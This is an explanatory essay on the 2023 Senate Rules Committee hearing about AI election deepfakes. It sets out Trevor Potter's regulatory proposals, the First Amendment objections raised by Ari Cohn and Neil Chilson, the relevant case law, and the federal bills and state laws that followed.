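# Trevor Potter and the First Amendment objections to election deepfake rules at the 2023 Senate hearing

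## The hearing, the bills and the constitutional tests

On 27 September 2023 the US Senate Rules Committee, which handles federal election law, held a hearing titled "AI and the Future of Our Elections". It concerned deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Senators wanted to know whether Congress could ban deepfakes of candidates, or at least require labels on them, without violating the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

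Several election deepfakes had already appeared before the hearing. The chairwoman, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, opened with a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren declaring that people from the opposing party should not be able to vote, according to the official transcript, the Senate Rules Committee's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). Nearly 200,000 users saw the video in a week. Shortly before Chicago's 2023 mayoral election, someone anonymously released a video in which an imitation of a candidate's voice reminisced about days when police could kill 17 or 18 people and nobody would "bat an eye". Potter reported in his written testimony, *Statement of Trevor Potter* (2023), that viewers had watched it thousands of times before it came down.

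Trevor Potter, a Republican election lawyer, told the committee that narrow rules against deceptive election deepfakes would be constitutional. Two other witnesses, Ari Cohn and Neil Chilson, doubted that anyone could write such rules.

### The witnesses

Klobuchar introduced three of the five witnesses: Potter, Minnesota's secretary of state Steve Simon, and Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, introduced Cohn and Chilson. This followed the usual practice in Congress, where each party picks its own witnesses, so the Democrats had brought in a Republican, Potter, to defend regulation. Potter had also testified before the committee in March 2021.

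Potter's last appointment to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, came from President George H. W. Bush, and Potter served as its chairman. He was general counsel to John McCain's presidential campaigns in 2000 and 2008 and advised the drafters of the 2002 campaign finance law that McCain sponsored. In 2002 he founded Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that argues for stricter campaign laws. He is still its president, according to *Trevor Potter*, his author page at the law journal Just Security, but an executive director, Adav Noti, took over running its programmes in January 2024.

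Cohn, a First Amendment and defamation lawyer, was free speech counsel at TechFreedom, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology law and civil liberties. He later became lead counsel for technology policy at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), according to its podcast episode *Tech check*. TechFreedom's newsletter *First Amendment Gumbo* has since announced his return to his old post. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, was a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank at Utah State University, and had been acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. He is now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, according to *Neil Chilson*, a profile by the technology think tank ITIF.

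### Potter's three proposals

Potter began with the FEC's existing power to enforce the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which means falsely claiming to speak or raise money for a candidate or party. He wanted the FEC to state in a formal rule that the ban covers fakes made with AI, as the advocacy group Public Citizen had asked it to do. He also wanted Congress to widen the ban. The ban on falsely speaking for someone else applies only to candidates, their staff and their agents, and only when the false message damages the candidate or party it is attributed to. Potter wanted to extend it to everyone and drop the requirement of damage. The FEC had been asking Congress for a similar change since 2004.

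His second proposal was a new law against using AI for electoral fraud or manipulation. He thought the first proposal was too narrow on its own, because some of the worst uses of AI need not involve a candidate's face or voice. The new law would cover attempts to deceive voters or disrupt the running of an election, including attempts by foreign governments.

Potter's third proposal was to require a disclaimer in ads that AI had materially altered or created. Federal law already requires disclaimers, which are notices within an ad that state facts such as who paid for it. He suggested that the content of the new disclaimer could vary with the level of concern. A basic notice would state only that the sponsor had used AI, while a fuller one would explain how, and what the AI depicted or imitated. He saw the second proposal, prohibition, as the remedy for the most harmful fraud and the disclaimer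 as the remedy for other material uses.

Potter listed three options for enforcement without choosing among them. The FEC could apply its existing civil procedure, which he called "often gridlocked and slow". Congress could create criminal penalties for the Justice Department to enforce, or a private right of action that would let a candidate depicted in a deepfake go straight to federal court for a quick order. Speed matters because a ruling after election day is of little use to the candidate. But stronger remedies also face stronger constitutional objections. Chilson told Fischer that lawyers who advise campaigns grow cautious when the possible penalty is large, and that they would keep lawful material out of ads as well.

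### From S. 2770 to S. 1213

The hearing discussed two bills. Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just introduced S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of candidates for federal office. Republicans Susan Collins and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet had joined them. The other bill, S. 1596, would have required a disclaimer on political ads that contain AI-generated images. Yvette Clarke of New York led the effort in the House.

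The committee voted almost eight months later, on 15 May 2024. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), a law firm's account of the meeting, covers three bills, none of them S. 1596. A newer disclaimer bill, S. 3875, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, dealt with the same subject. It applied to ads that expressly support or oppose a candidate, ads that solicit contributions, and ads that mention a candidate between 120 days before a primary and the general election. It set a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per ad for sponsors who left out the notice. The bill exempted minor alterations, and edits that would not give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of the original. At the hearing, Cohn had warned that voters would learn nothing from a label on every ad, and Klobuchar had replied that she wanted to look carefully at which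 ads a disclaimer should cover. The exemption in S. 3875 partly meets Cohn's objection.

As Mintz described it, S. 2770 included a version of Potter's private right of action that would let a person whose voice or likeness appeared in a prohibited deepfake sue for damages and for a court order against it. The third bill, S. 3897, only directed a federal agency to write voluntary AI guidelines for election officials.

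The committee approved all three bills, the ban and the disclaimer bill by 9 votes to 2 and the guidelines by 11 to 0, according to *Senate rules committee ai election safeguards bills*, a copy of a report in The Verge. Democrats held nine of the committee's seats, and Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that only the guidelines bill won any Republican support on the panel. Hawley, Collins and Ricketts, the Republicans whose support was the basis for calling S. 2770 bipartisan, did not sit on the committee. Fischer backed the guidelines but opposed the other two bills, arguing that they did not balance innovation and free speech against the danger of fraud.

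Neither restriction became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the bills lapsed. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban on 31 March 2025 as S. 1213, with Hawley, Coons, Collins and Bennet as cosponsors. By then Republicans controlled the Senate. Legisletter's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the Rules Committee, so a party-line committee vote would now defeat the bill.

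The bill went to that committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's database entry, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), shows no action since. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in June 2026, still listed both S. 1213 and its House counterpart, H.R. 5272, as introduced. As of December 2026 there is no sign of later movement, and both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats tried again without Republican partners in June 2026, when Jeff Merkley, with Alex Padilla, Peter Welch and two others, introduced the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026*, which would prohibit distributing false AI-generated election media.

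Congress has acted against other harmful images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. Rules on campaign material face different resistance, much of it due to the tests that courts apply to political speech.

### Strict scrutiny and exacting scrutiny

In a First Amendment challenge, a court first decides whether the rule restricts speech because of its content. If it does, the court will usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored, and uses the least restrictive means. A ban on deceptive media about candidates restricts speech by content, because whether a video breaks the law depends on what it shows. Strict scrutiny has exceptions for a few traditional categories of speech, including fraud, that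 the First Amendment protects weakly or not at all. Potter classed the worst deepfakes as fraud, but Cohn objected that fraud in law generally requires someone who relied on the lie and suffered a loss.

Cohn took the committee through strict scrutiny as three questions, and the government has to win on all of them.

1. *Is the restriction necessary to serve a compelling interest?* Potter named the integrity of elections, and Cohn did not dispute that this matters. He disputed the need. Deepfakes had played little if any role in the 2020 presidential election, he told senators, and he saw no evidence that AI posed a unique threat.
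2. *Is the law narrowly tailored?* It must restrict no more speech than its purpose needs. Cohn argued that a ban on AI-generated political media would catch valuable speech. He also called a law confined to AI underinclusive, meaning that it leaves alone speech causing the same harm, in this case deceptive editing with older tools.
3. *Is there a less restrictive alternative?* Cohn offered two: teaching voters digital literacy, and counterspeech, which means answering false speech with true speech instead of banning it.

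A law can fail for being underinclusive, or restricting too little, because the gap casts doubt on the government's motive. When the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011, it pointed out that the state had left other violent entertainment alone. But in 2015 the Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, explaining that a state need not address every part of a problem at once. Underinclusiveness is therefore a serious objection to a law that covers only AI, but it doesn't automatically invalidate the law. The Florida case also shows that a restriction on campaign speech can survive strict scrutiny, though few do.

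Disclosure rules get a milder test called exacting scrutiny, under which the government must show a substantial relation between the requirement and a sufficiently important interest. The Court is more lenient because a disclaimer burdens a speaker but does not prevent anyone from speaking. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 decision on corporate spending in elections, the Court applied strict scrutiny to the ban on such spending and struck it down. It then applied exacting scrutiny to the disclaimer and disclosure rules in the same statute and upheld them by eight votes to one, because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking to them. In 2021, the Court narrowed the gap between the tests when it held, in a case about charities' donor lists, that exacting scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, although not the least restrictive means.

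Potter was relying on "exacting scrutiny", though nobody at the hearing used the term, when he cited *Citizens United* in support of AI disclaimers. He reasoned that if voters may learn who paid for an ad, they may surely learn that the person who seems to be speaking in it is a fake. Cohn told Fischer that existing disclaimers identify the speaker, and that the government would need a constitutionally sufficient interest to require an AI notice too. Potter's disclaimer is most likely to survive if a court treats it like the existing disclaimer about who paid for an ad. If a court instead saw it as forcing speakers to comment on their own message, it could apply strict scrutiny. Potter's proposed ban would face strict scrutiny in any case, unless it covered only fraud.

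### Where the witnesses agreed

Before the questioning began, Klobuchar asked the whole panel whether using AI to deceive voters posed at least a risk to elections, and the Senate Rules Committee transcript records nods. She then asked whether they should work to put guardrails in place, adding that she knew they differed on how, and the witnesses nodded again. Their second nod did not commit them to supporting a statute, because Simon's trusted sources of election information and Cohn's digital literacy would both count as guardrails.

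Cohn made a more specific concession in his opening statement, saying that the government's interest is "at its most compelling" when false speech concerns the mechanics of voting, such as where to vote or how to register. Simon had given an example from some twenty years earlier, a paper leaflet telling residents of one neighbourhood to vote on Tuesday if their surnames began with A to L and on Wednesday otherwise. Such a claim can be checked against the official rules, and a voter who believes it may lose the chance to vote. Cohn held that voters, not the government, should settle arguments over a candidate's character or views, where claims are usually open to dispute. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, remarking that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and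 procedures.

S. 2770 covered only depictions of candidates, so it was not aimed at this agreed ground. Merkley asked Simon about a call in which a fake Barack Obama tells people to vote on Wednesday. Simon thought the call was arguably already illegal as fraud, though perhaps not under election law. Because Obama was not a candidate, the bill would not have covered the call, but Potter's second proposal would have.

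There was less agreement on lies about candidates, but there was some. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Cohn on whether the government could regulate some highly realistic ads that knowingly put invented words in a candidate's mouth. Cohn agreed in principle but said he was "not sure how to get from point A to point B" in a way that would satisfy strict scrutiny.

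## Invented words, false claims and fraud

Potter expected courts to uphold a narrow ban on deepfakes of candidates because he saw a constitutional difference between lying about an opponent and inventing the opponent's words. He gave the argument in pieces, in his opening statement and in answers to several senators. Assembled from the Senate Rules Committee transcript, it runs like this:

1. The First Amendment protects what candidates say about their opponents, even when it is false. Potter's example to Ossoff was a candidate who misstates an opponent's position on abortion rights.
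2. The maker of a deepfake is doing something else, "falsifying the speaker", so that voters think they are hearing the opponent.
3. Voters have a First Amendment interest in knowing who is speaking to them.
4. Nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters.
5. A narrow ban would therefore be valid, because the government has a compelling interest in honest elections and no private right weighs against it.

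As an example, he told Welch that someone could feed his testimony into a computer, copy his voice and produce a recording of him telling the senators that the hearing was ridiculous and that they should not regulate any of this.

Merkley asked Potter whether an ad that falsely quotes an opponent violates current law. Potter first said no, then said "wait a minute" and distinguished two cases. He said a candidate who characterises an opponent's words, however unfairly, does not violate the law, but one who makes up a quotation and attributes it to the opponent might, because the FEC could treat that as misrepresenting the other candidate. On this reasoning, a made-up quotation in a leaflet falls into the same category as a deepfake, so the distinction has little to do with AI.

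A made-up quotation is also a false claim about an opponent, which makes it harder to separate invented words from false claims. Voters who read the quotation in a leaflet end up with the same false belief as those who watch a fake video of the opponent saying it, but the video gives voters more reason to believe it. They can discount a quotation because they know a rival supplied it, whereas a convincing video seems to come from the opponent. Potter made roughly this point to Klobuchar when he said that voters use the speaker's identity to decide whether to believe a message.

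That is a good reason to think deepfakes are worse than ordinary campaign lies, but a weaker reason to ban them. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court relied on voters' interest in being informed to uphold disclaimer requirements, and a clear label would tell voters that the voice was fake. Potter therefore needed his point about fraud to justify a ban.

### *Alvarez* and the elements of fraud

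Cohn's main objection was that most of the deepfakes under discussion are not fraud in the legal sense. In his written statement, *Testimony of Ari Cohn* (2023), he based this objection on the 2012 Supreme Court decision *United States v. Alvarez*.

Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, said at his first meeting that he was a retired marine and held the Congressional Medal of Honor, which he had never received. He pleaded guilty under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, but kept the right to challenge the law. Six Supreme Court justices voted to strike it down, for two different sets of reasons (opinions available on FindLaw).

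Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four, one short of a majority. He rejected the government's view that false statements as a class fall outside the First Amendment. The earlier cases in which the Court called such statements worthless, he explained, involved defamation, fraud or some other recognised legal harm, while the Stolen Valor Act targeted "falsity and nothing more". He concluded that the Act failed strict scrutiny because the government had not shown either that lies like Alvarez's damaged the honours system or that public exposure would not correct them. Kennedy left room to punish false claims made "to effect a fraud or secure moneys or other valuable considerations", such as job offers.

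Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, applied a more lenient test to lies about easily verifiable facts. He thought Congress could write a better law by requiring proof that the lie caused specific harm or was at least material, or by covering only settings where harm is likely. He warned that this would be difficult in politics, where a lie is more likely to change what people do, because it may win votes, but a prosecution can also change an election's result.

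Breyer noted that fraud statutes typically require a material misrepresentation, a victim who relied on it, and actual injury. Cohn added that the speaker must know the statement is false. A deepfake of a candidate meets some of these elements more easily than others.

- *Knowing falsity.* Someone who fabricates a speech knows that it is false, and S. 2770 covered only people who knowingly distributed deceptive media.
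- *Materiality.* The falsehood has to matter to the victim's decision. An invented racist remark would matter to many voters. S. 2770 had a related test, whether a reasonable person would come away with a fundamentally different understanding of what the candidate said or did, but a viewer can be badly wrong about something that has no bearing on a vote.
- *Reliance.* The victim has to believe the falsehood and act on it. Here a voter would have to switch sides or stay at home because of the fake. Ballots are secret, and few voters could say which of many impressions decided them.
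- *Injury.* Acting on the falsehood has to cost the victim something, which in ordinary cases means money. Under a Massachusetts jury instruction, *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024), the plaintiff must have suffered "some financial loss". A deceived voter usually loses none.

A candidate depicted in a deepfake may lose a great deal but is not the person deceived, so the candidate's complaint looks more like defamation, which concerns harm to reputation. S. 2770 gave candidates the right to sue and, according to Cohn, treated every violation as defamation without requiring any damage to reputation. Potter also wanted courts to be able to act before election day, when no voter would yet have relied on the fake at the polls.

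Cohn told Ossoff that fraud "generally" requires reliance and damages. But in *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove either one under the federal mail and wire fraud statutes, because those statutes punish the scheme whether or not it succeeds. A law can therefore omit both requirements and still be a fraud law. The schemes those statutes cover generally aim at money or property, however. A deepfake of a candidate asking for donations would fit, though one meant only to sway votes fits much less well. Cohn accepted that S. 2770 would cover some fraud involving donations.

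If election deepfakes are fraud because elected office is a paid job and Kennedy mentioned job offers, then ordinary campaign lies are fraud too. A candidate who wins by lying about an opponent's voting record gets the same job by deceiving the same voters, and Potter wanted to keep such lies protected.

The passages on impersonation in *Alvarez* support Potter better, though he did not raise them at the hearing. Kennedy accepted laws against impersonating government officers, even where they may not require proof of financial loss, because they protect the integrity of government processes. Breyer thought the closest comparison to the Stolen Valor Act was perhaps trademark law, which stops sellers from using a name or symbol in ways likely to confuse customers about who made the goods. He cited a 1997 appeals court decision that applied trademark law to a political organisation, but took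 no position on whether it was right.

Laws against impersonation and trademark infringement deal with lies about who is speaking or selling, so they are much closer than fraud law to Potter's complaint about "falsifying the speaker". They don't settle the matter for him, because a candidate is not speaking for the government, trademark law mostly concerns commerce, and Breyer observed that impersonation statutes typically focus on acts and not on speech alone. Still, a ban written as a rule against impersonation would not require finding a voter who relied on the fake and lost something, which is the hardest part of Cohn's objection.

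### *Lucas* and the Massachusetts ban on campaign lies

Three years after *Alvarez*, Massachusetts defended a law against campaign lies by arguing that it covered only fraud and defamation. The state lost the case, *Commonwealth vs. Melissa Lucas* (2015), in its Supreme Judicial Court, and Cohn cited the decision as his precedent against S. 2770. The law made it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, to knowingly publish a false statement designed or tending to help or hurt a candidate. It also covered false written statements about ballot questions.

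In October 2014 a political committee chaired by Melissa Lucas sent brochures attacking Brian Mannal, a state representative. According to the brochures, Mannal had earned nearly $140,000 in tax money representing criminals and now wanted the public to pay lawyers like himself to help convicted sex offenders. About two weeks before the election, Mannal applied for a criminal complaint against Lucas, held a press conference and announced that the brochures "could put her behind bars". The committee held back a radio ad. Mannal won by 205 votes. The hearing on probable cause to charge Lucas took place more than a month after the election.

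The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found that the law did not require two elements of fraud, reliance and damage. It was not a defamation law either, because it also covered ballot questions and flattering lies that candidates told about themselves. As a fallback, the state argued that fraudulent speech needs no concrete victim when it threatens the integrity of government processes. The court answered that the state had not shown that the speech covered by the law posed an actual and substantial threat to elections. Potter's appeal to the integrity of elections would need the same kind of evidence.

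Potter could accept the result in *Lucas*, because the brochures characterised Mannal's work and motives, and Potter wanted to leave that sort of attack unregulated. The decision also rests on the Massachusetts constitution, so it doesn't bind federal courts, although the judges drew on federal First Amendment cases. The court's reasoning about fraud is more of a problem for him. Like the law in *Lucas*, S. 2770 did not require reliance or harm, and Cohn quoted the court's point that a law that covers some fraud still faces scrutiny if it also covers speech that is not fraud. Potter's private right of action also carries a risk, because a candidate could announce a lawsuit over a damaging ad just as Mannal announced his complaint.

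### The opinion Klobuchar cited

Klobuchar told the committee that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had stated in a recent 7 to 2 decision that the First Amendment does not shield fraud, and she named the six justices who joined Barrett. She did not name the case, but it was almost certainly *United States v. Hansen*. According to SCOTUSblog's case page, the Court decided it 7 to 2 on 23 June 2023, three months before the hearing, in an opinion by Barrett. Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor dissented, so the seven justices in the majority were the ones Klobuchar named.

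Helaman Hansen promised noncitizens a path to citizenship through a fake adult adoption programme. He was guilty of mail and wire fraud, but the Supreme Court case concerned a separate charge of encouraging two people to stay in the country unlawfully. Hansen argued that the law behind this charge was so broad that it made ordinary advocacy a crime. As SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court narrowly interprets ban on “encouraging or inducing” immigrants to remain* (2023) explains, he conceded that the law could validly apply to him. The justices therefore did not need to decide what counts as fraud.

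Barrett did say that the First Amendment does not protect "fraudulent representations through speech for personal gain", a line quoted in *There’s no First Amendment right to defraud the United States government* (2023), an article by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The wording Klobuchar used goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc*. Illinois had accused fundraisers of telling donors that a significant part of each dollar would go to a charity's work, knowing that 15 cents or less would. The Massachusetts judges pointed out in *Lucas* that fraud in the Illinois case required proof that the fundraisers meant to mislead their listeners and succeeded.

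Klobuchar was right that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and Cohn did not dispute it. The dispute was over whether a deepfake that wins votes without taking anyone's money is fraud, and neither decision supports her on that question.

### Testing the line on real and imagined ads

Potter objected to deepfakes because the candidate never said the words and because voters are wrong about who is speaking. These two problems usually occur together, but some of the witnesses' examples involve only one of them, or neither.

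Cohn gave Ossoff two examples of edited speeches. In 2012 Mitt Romney's campaign cut lines from a Barack Obama speech so that his remarks about the infrastructure supporting business owners seemed to belittle them. In 2020 Joe Biden's campaign was accused of cutting about 19 sentences from a Donald Trump rally speech so that Trump seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. Potter discussed both examples when he answered Welch, although he misremembered the first as a Romney speech. He called them "defensible, permissible political speech", because the speakers had really said the words and the campaigns were interpreting or misinterpreting them.

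This answer is consistent, but either ad could mislead viewers as badly as a deepfake, and they have no more reason to suspect it. Cohn's written statement contains a harder example that Potter did not discuss. In 2020 critics accused Congressman Steve Scalise of altering a video in which an activist questioned Biden about redirecting funding. The edit moved the words "for police" from elsewhere in the video to the end of the question. The words were real, but the activist had never asked that question. If Potter allows the edit because each word is genuine, someone could build almost any sentence from a long enough recording. If he forbids it, he needs a rule for deciding when an edit of real speech counts as an invented statement.

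The reverse problem arose when a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, ran an ad that used AI to copy the voice of a candidate it opposed. The voice read out posts the candidate had written on social media. Potter wrote in his written statement that a listener could reasonably have taken the voice for the candidate's own if the group had not publicly acknowledged using AI. He did not say whether his ban should cover the ad. It falls on the permitted side of the line he drew for Welch because the words were authentic, but it also had a fake speaker, which he objected to in his answer to Ossoff. A disclaimer seems enough here, since voters who know the voice is artificial still learn what the candidate wrote.

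Potter was clearer about a presidential campaign's fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became a public face of the pandemic response. He wrote that this ad "went further", because it depicted an event that never happened and a reasonable person could easily have believed it. Klobuchar called the ad a lie and gave it as an example of what S. 2770 was meant to stop. The images contain no invented words, but Potter also objected to showing people doing things they never did. The best defence of the ad is Cohn's general argument about altered media, that a technically false depiction can characterise a candidate's position. The campaign could say that the hug stood for Trump's closeness to Fauci during the pandemic. That defence works for a drawing, which nobody mistakes for evidence, but works poorly for an image that passes as a photograph. Of the real ads,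 this is therefore the one that Potter's distinction handles best.

When Welch asked why anyone should be allowed to show him saying something he never said in a place he never went, Chilson gave the example of a fake video that made its subject look good. He thought it would be hard to draw a line that banned damaging fakes but not flattering ones. Potter did not respond at the hearing, but his written proposals would make both illegal by removing the requirement of damage from the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. This rule is more consistent, because voters are deceived either way. It also takes the law further from defamation, because it covers videos that do not harm the person shown. Cohn objected to S. 2770 on that ground, since a supporter's flattering deepfake would count as defamation under the bill.

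Chilson gave his last example when Senator Alex Padilla of California asked about the benefits of AI in elections. A campaign can upload a video of its candidate and get back a version in another language, with the image altered so that the candidate appears to be speaking it. Nobody asked Potter about this, and he did not address it. His proposed extension of the misrepresentation ban would not apply, because a campaign that runs its own candidate's ad is not falsely claiming to speak for the candidate. S. 2770 could have applied. As Cohn pointed out, it had no exception for candidates who distribute fakes of themselves, and its definition included video that would make a reasonable person believe someone had said something they had not. Some voters might be misled, for instance if they cared whether a candidate spoke Spanish, but a short notice would correct that impression. A ban would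 deprive the campaign of a cheap way to reach people in their own language.

S. 2770 as introduced therefore prohibited more than Potter's distinction at the hearing would have. Cohn thought the Romney and Scalise edits would apparently have violated the bill if their makers had used AI, but Potter had called the Romney ad permissible. Potter's organisation, Campaign Legal Center, nevertheless supported the bill, which it described in May 2024 as "narrowly tailored to prohibit only the most pernicious uses of AI" (Campaign Legal Center, 2024). A ban that followed Potter's distinction would have to allow misleading cuts of genuine recordings, whatever software produced them.

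Cohn conceded to Ossoff that some ban was possible in principle, but called the idea "pie in the sky". He also accepted Ossoff's summary of his position, that the nature of the speech matters rather than the technology. In his written statement he was slightly more open, granting that regulation was not impossible if Congress took "extreme care". Potter also told Welch that the statute had to be narrow and carefully crafted, and that its language would be "the key question".

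## Vagueness, satire and the wording of a ban

Potter left the drafting to Congress, so Cohn and Chilson aimed their objections at a text that senators already had, S. 2770. As introduced, it banned anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. Cohn reproduced the definition in his written statement. In plain words, it had three conditions:

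1. The item was the product of AI or machine learning, which had either put new content into existing media or generated the whole thing.
2. It appeared authentic.
3. It would mislead a reasonable person who took into account its quality and where it appeared. This could happen in two ways. The person might come away with a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of what the candidate said or did than the original would have given. Or the person might believe that someone had said, done or looked like something they had not.

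The bill exempted parody and satire, as well as news outlets that disclosed doubts about the material's authenticity.

The second test in the third condition is close to the line Potter drew, because it depends on whether someone invented the words or conduct. The first test also covers misleading cuts of genuine recordings, which Potter wanted to leave alone.

### Defining AI and deception

Chilson told Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, that "artificial intelligence" has no agreed legal or even technical definition. His written statement, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (2023), described an imaginary account manager, Sarah, making a campaign ad. Sarah asks ChatGPT for ten variations on an idea and edits the script in Word, which predicts her text. She uses Google Translate to put it into Spanish and Hmong. Her team finds stock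 photos tagged by a computer vision algorithm and shoots new footage with a camera that detects faces and steadies the picture. The editors replace power lines with blue sky, erase bystanders, and improve the lighting and the actors' looks. They then use a tool called HeyGen to make the actors appear to speak Hindi. Chilson concluded that lawyers would struggle to say definitively that an ad contained no AI-generated content.

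This is a strong objection to any rule that applies whenever an ad uses AI, such as the disclaimer in S. 1596. It is weaker against S. 2770, where AI use was only the first of three conditions. Removing a power line does not change anyone's idea of what a candidate said. Of everything Sarah's team did, only the dubbing and the retouched faces might come close to violating the ban.

Hagerty asked whether Joe Biden's campaign could break such a law by using AI photo software to make Biden look younger on its website. Chilson thought it potentially could, according to the Senate Rules Committee transcript, and wondered why the software should be illegal when makeup and flattering lighting were not. Klobuchar answered that the bill targeted materially deceptive ads, not "just any cosmetic changes." Simon agreed with her. He admitted that drawing the line might be difficult but thought courts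 could do it with a materiality test, much as they would with a false claim that breath mints cure cancer.

The text supported Klobuchar only in part. A smoother face would hardly give voters a "fundamentally different" impression of Biden, so it would not meet the first test. But the second test covered "any appearance" that the person did not exhibit, and it lacked the word "fundamentally". A court could rely on "materially" in the ban to excuse retouching, but a campaign lawyer could not be sure that it would. Adding "fundamentally" to the second test would have fixed the problem.

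Simon's comparison to breath mints is a poor one, because the law protects commercial advertising less than political speech. Chilson pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can punish ads likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but that the same standard would be unconstitutional for political ads.

Fischer asked Cohn about the "reasonable person" standard. He replied that an educated viewer might see through an edit that would fool someone with less schooling, so the standard did not suit political speech. Viewers do differ in this way, but courts in many fields use the standard to ask how an ordinary member of the audience would understand something. Two federal judges have since held that state deepfake laws were too vague, but both objected to phrases other than "reasonable person".

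### Too much speech and too little

Under S. 2770, an ad counted as deceptive if an AI edit left viewers with a fundamentally different impression from the source clip, even when what the ad conveyed was true. Chilson worried that merely quoting an opponent with modern editing software could lead to a defamation suit. That seems exaggerated for a fair quotation, but a campaign that cuts a rambling speech down to its real point may change the impression a good deal, and the bill did not allow truth as a defence.

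The ban also had no limit on audience or time. Cohn observed that a fake sent to a relative would be as illegal as one broadcast to millions, and that the law would apply as soon as someone became a candidate.

To show the danger of such breadth, he cited *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a 2016 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. In 2010 the List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission under an Ohio law against false statements about candidates, and the billboard's owner refused to put the ad up. The judges accepted that Ohio had compelling interests in honest elections but struck down the law because it was not narrowly tailored to them. The law punished a lie about a candidate's shoe size the same way as a lie about an important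 vote. It also applied months before an election, when there is plenty of time to reply, not only on the eve of one.

S. 2770 was narrower than Ohio's law because it covered fabricated media rather than every false statement, but it had the same problem with timing. It could also still apply to something as trivial as a candidate's shoe size, because a cloned voice giving the wrong size would make listeners believe the candidate had said something he had not.

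Cohn and Chilson also complained that the bill ignored deceptive edits made without AI. Chilson called it an "incumbent protection act", since expensive hand-editing would stay legal while challengers lost a cheap alternative. Cohn added that foreign operatives beyond the reach of US courts would continue, and that voters who thought such fakes were illegal might be less on guard against them. The objection about foreigners is weak, because it would count against almost any law on online speech. The one about hand-made fakes is stronger, but Congress could meet it by banning realistic fabrications whatever tools produced them. Potter's proposal to extend the fraudulent misrepresentation ban already did this, but his second proposal, like S. 2770, singled out AI.

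At the hearing, Potter agreed that a statute had to be narrow, but he did not defend the bill's wording. Campaign Legal Center endorsed S. 2770 as "narrowly tailored" eight months after the hearing. That description does not seem to fit a ban with no time limit and no exception for private messages.

### The exemption for satire

Potter did not discuss satire or parody at the hearing. Klobuchar told the committee twice that the bill allowed satire, and nobody asked her how the exemption would work.

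An exemption helps satirists only if they can predict that a court will call their work satire. Parody depends on resemblance, so a closer imitation can make the joke sharper but also make confusion more likely. Confusion also depends on where people see the parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock campaign ad, labelled as a parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice described her as the "ultimate diversity hire". According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Elon Musk shared the video on X, his social network, and Mary Franson, a Republican in Minnesota's legislature, shared Musk's post, both without saying that the video was a parody.

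A court applying a satire exemption would have to decide whether the video was satire in each of the three posts. If the exemption depends on the video's content, someone could remove the label to deceive voters and still be exempt. But under an exemption based on presentation, a person could break the law by passing on a joke without altering the video.

Speakers would also have to pay legal costs to find out whether the exemption protected them. As Cohn read S. 2770, a speaker who defeated a candidate's claim for damages might recover legal fees, but one who defeated a request for a court order could not. A candidate could therefore wear critics down with weak cases, even if the exemption eventually protected them.

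### California

People who make or share political satire have since challenged deepfake laws in three states. None of the laws matches what Potter proposed.

| | Technology covered | Who could enforce it | Satire | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter's proposed bans | Any for misrepresentation, AI for electoral fraud | FEC, prosecutors or depicted candidates, as options | Not discussed at the hearing | None |
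| California, AB 2839 | Any digital creation or alteration | Officials and anyone who received the fake | Allowed with a label | Unconstitutional, August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | AI or any "digital technology" | Officials, people depicted, candidates, voter groups | No exemption | Unconstitutional, January 2026 |
| Minnesota, section 609.771 | Any "technological representation" | Prosecutors, people depicted, injured candidates | Labelled parody falls outside the definition | Still enforceable, February 2026 |

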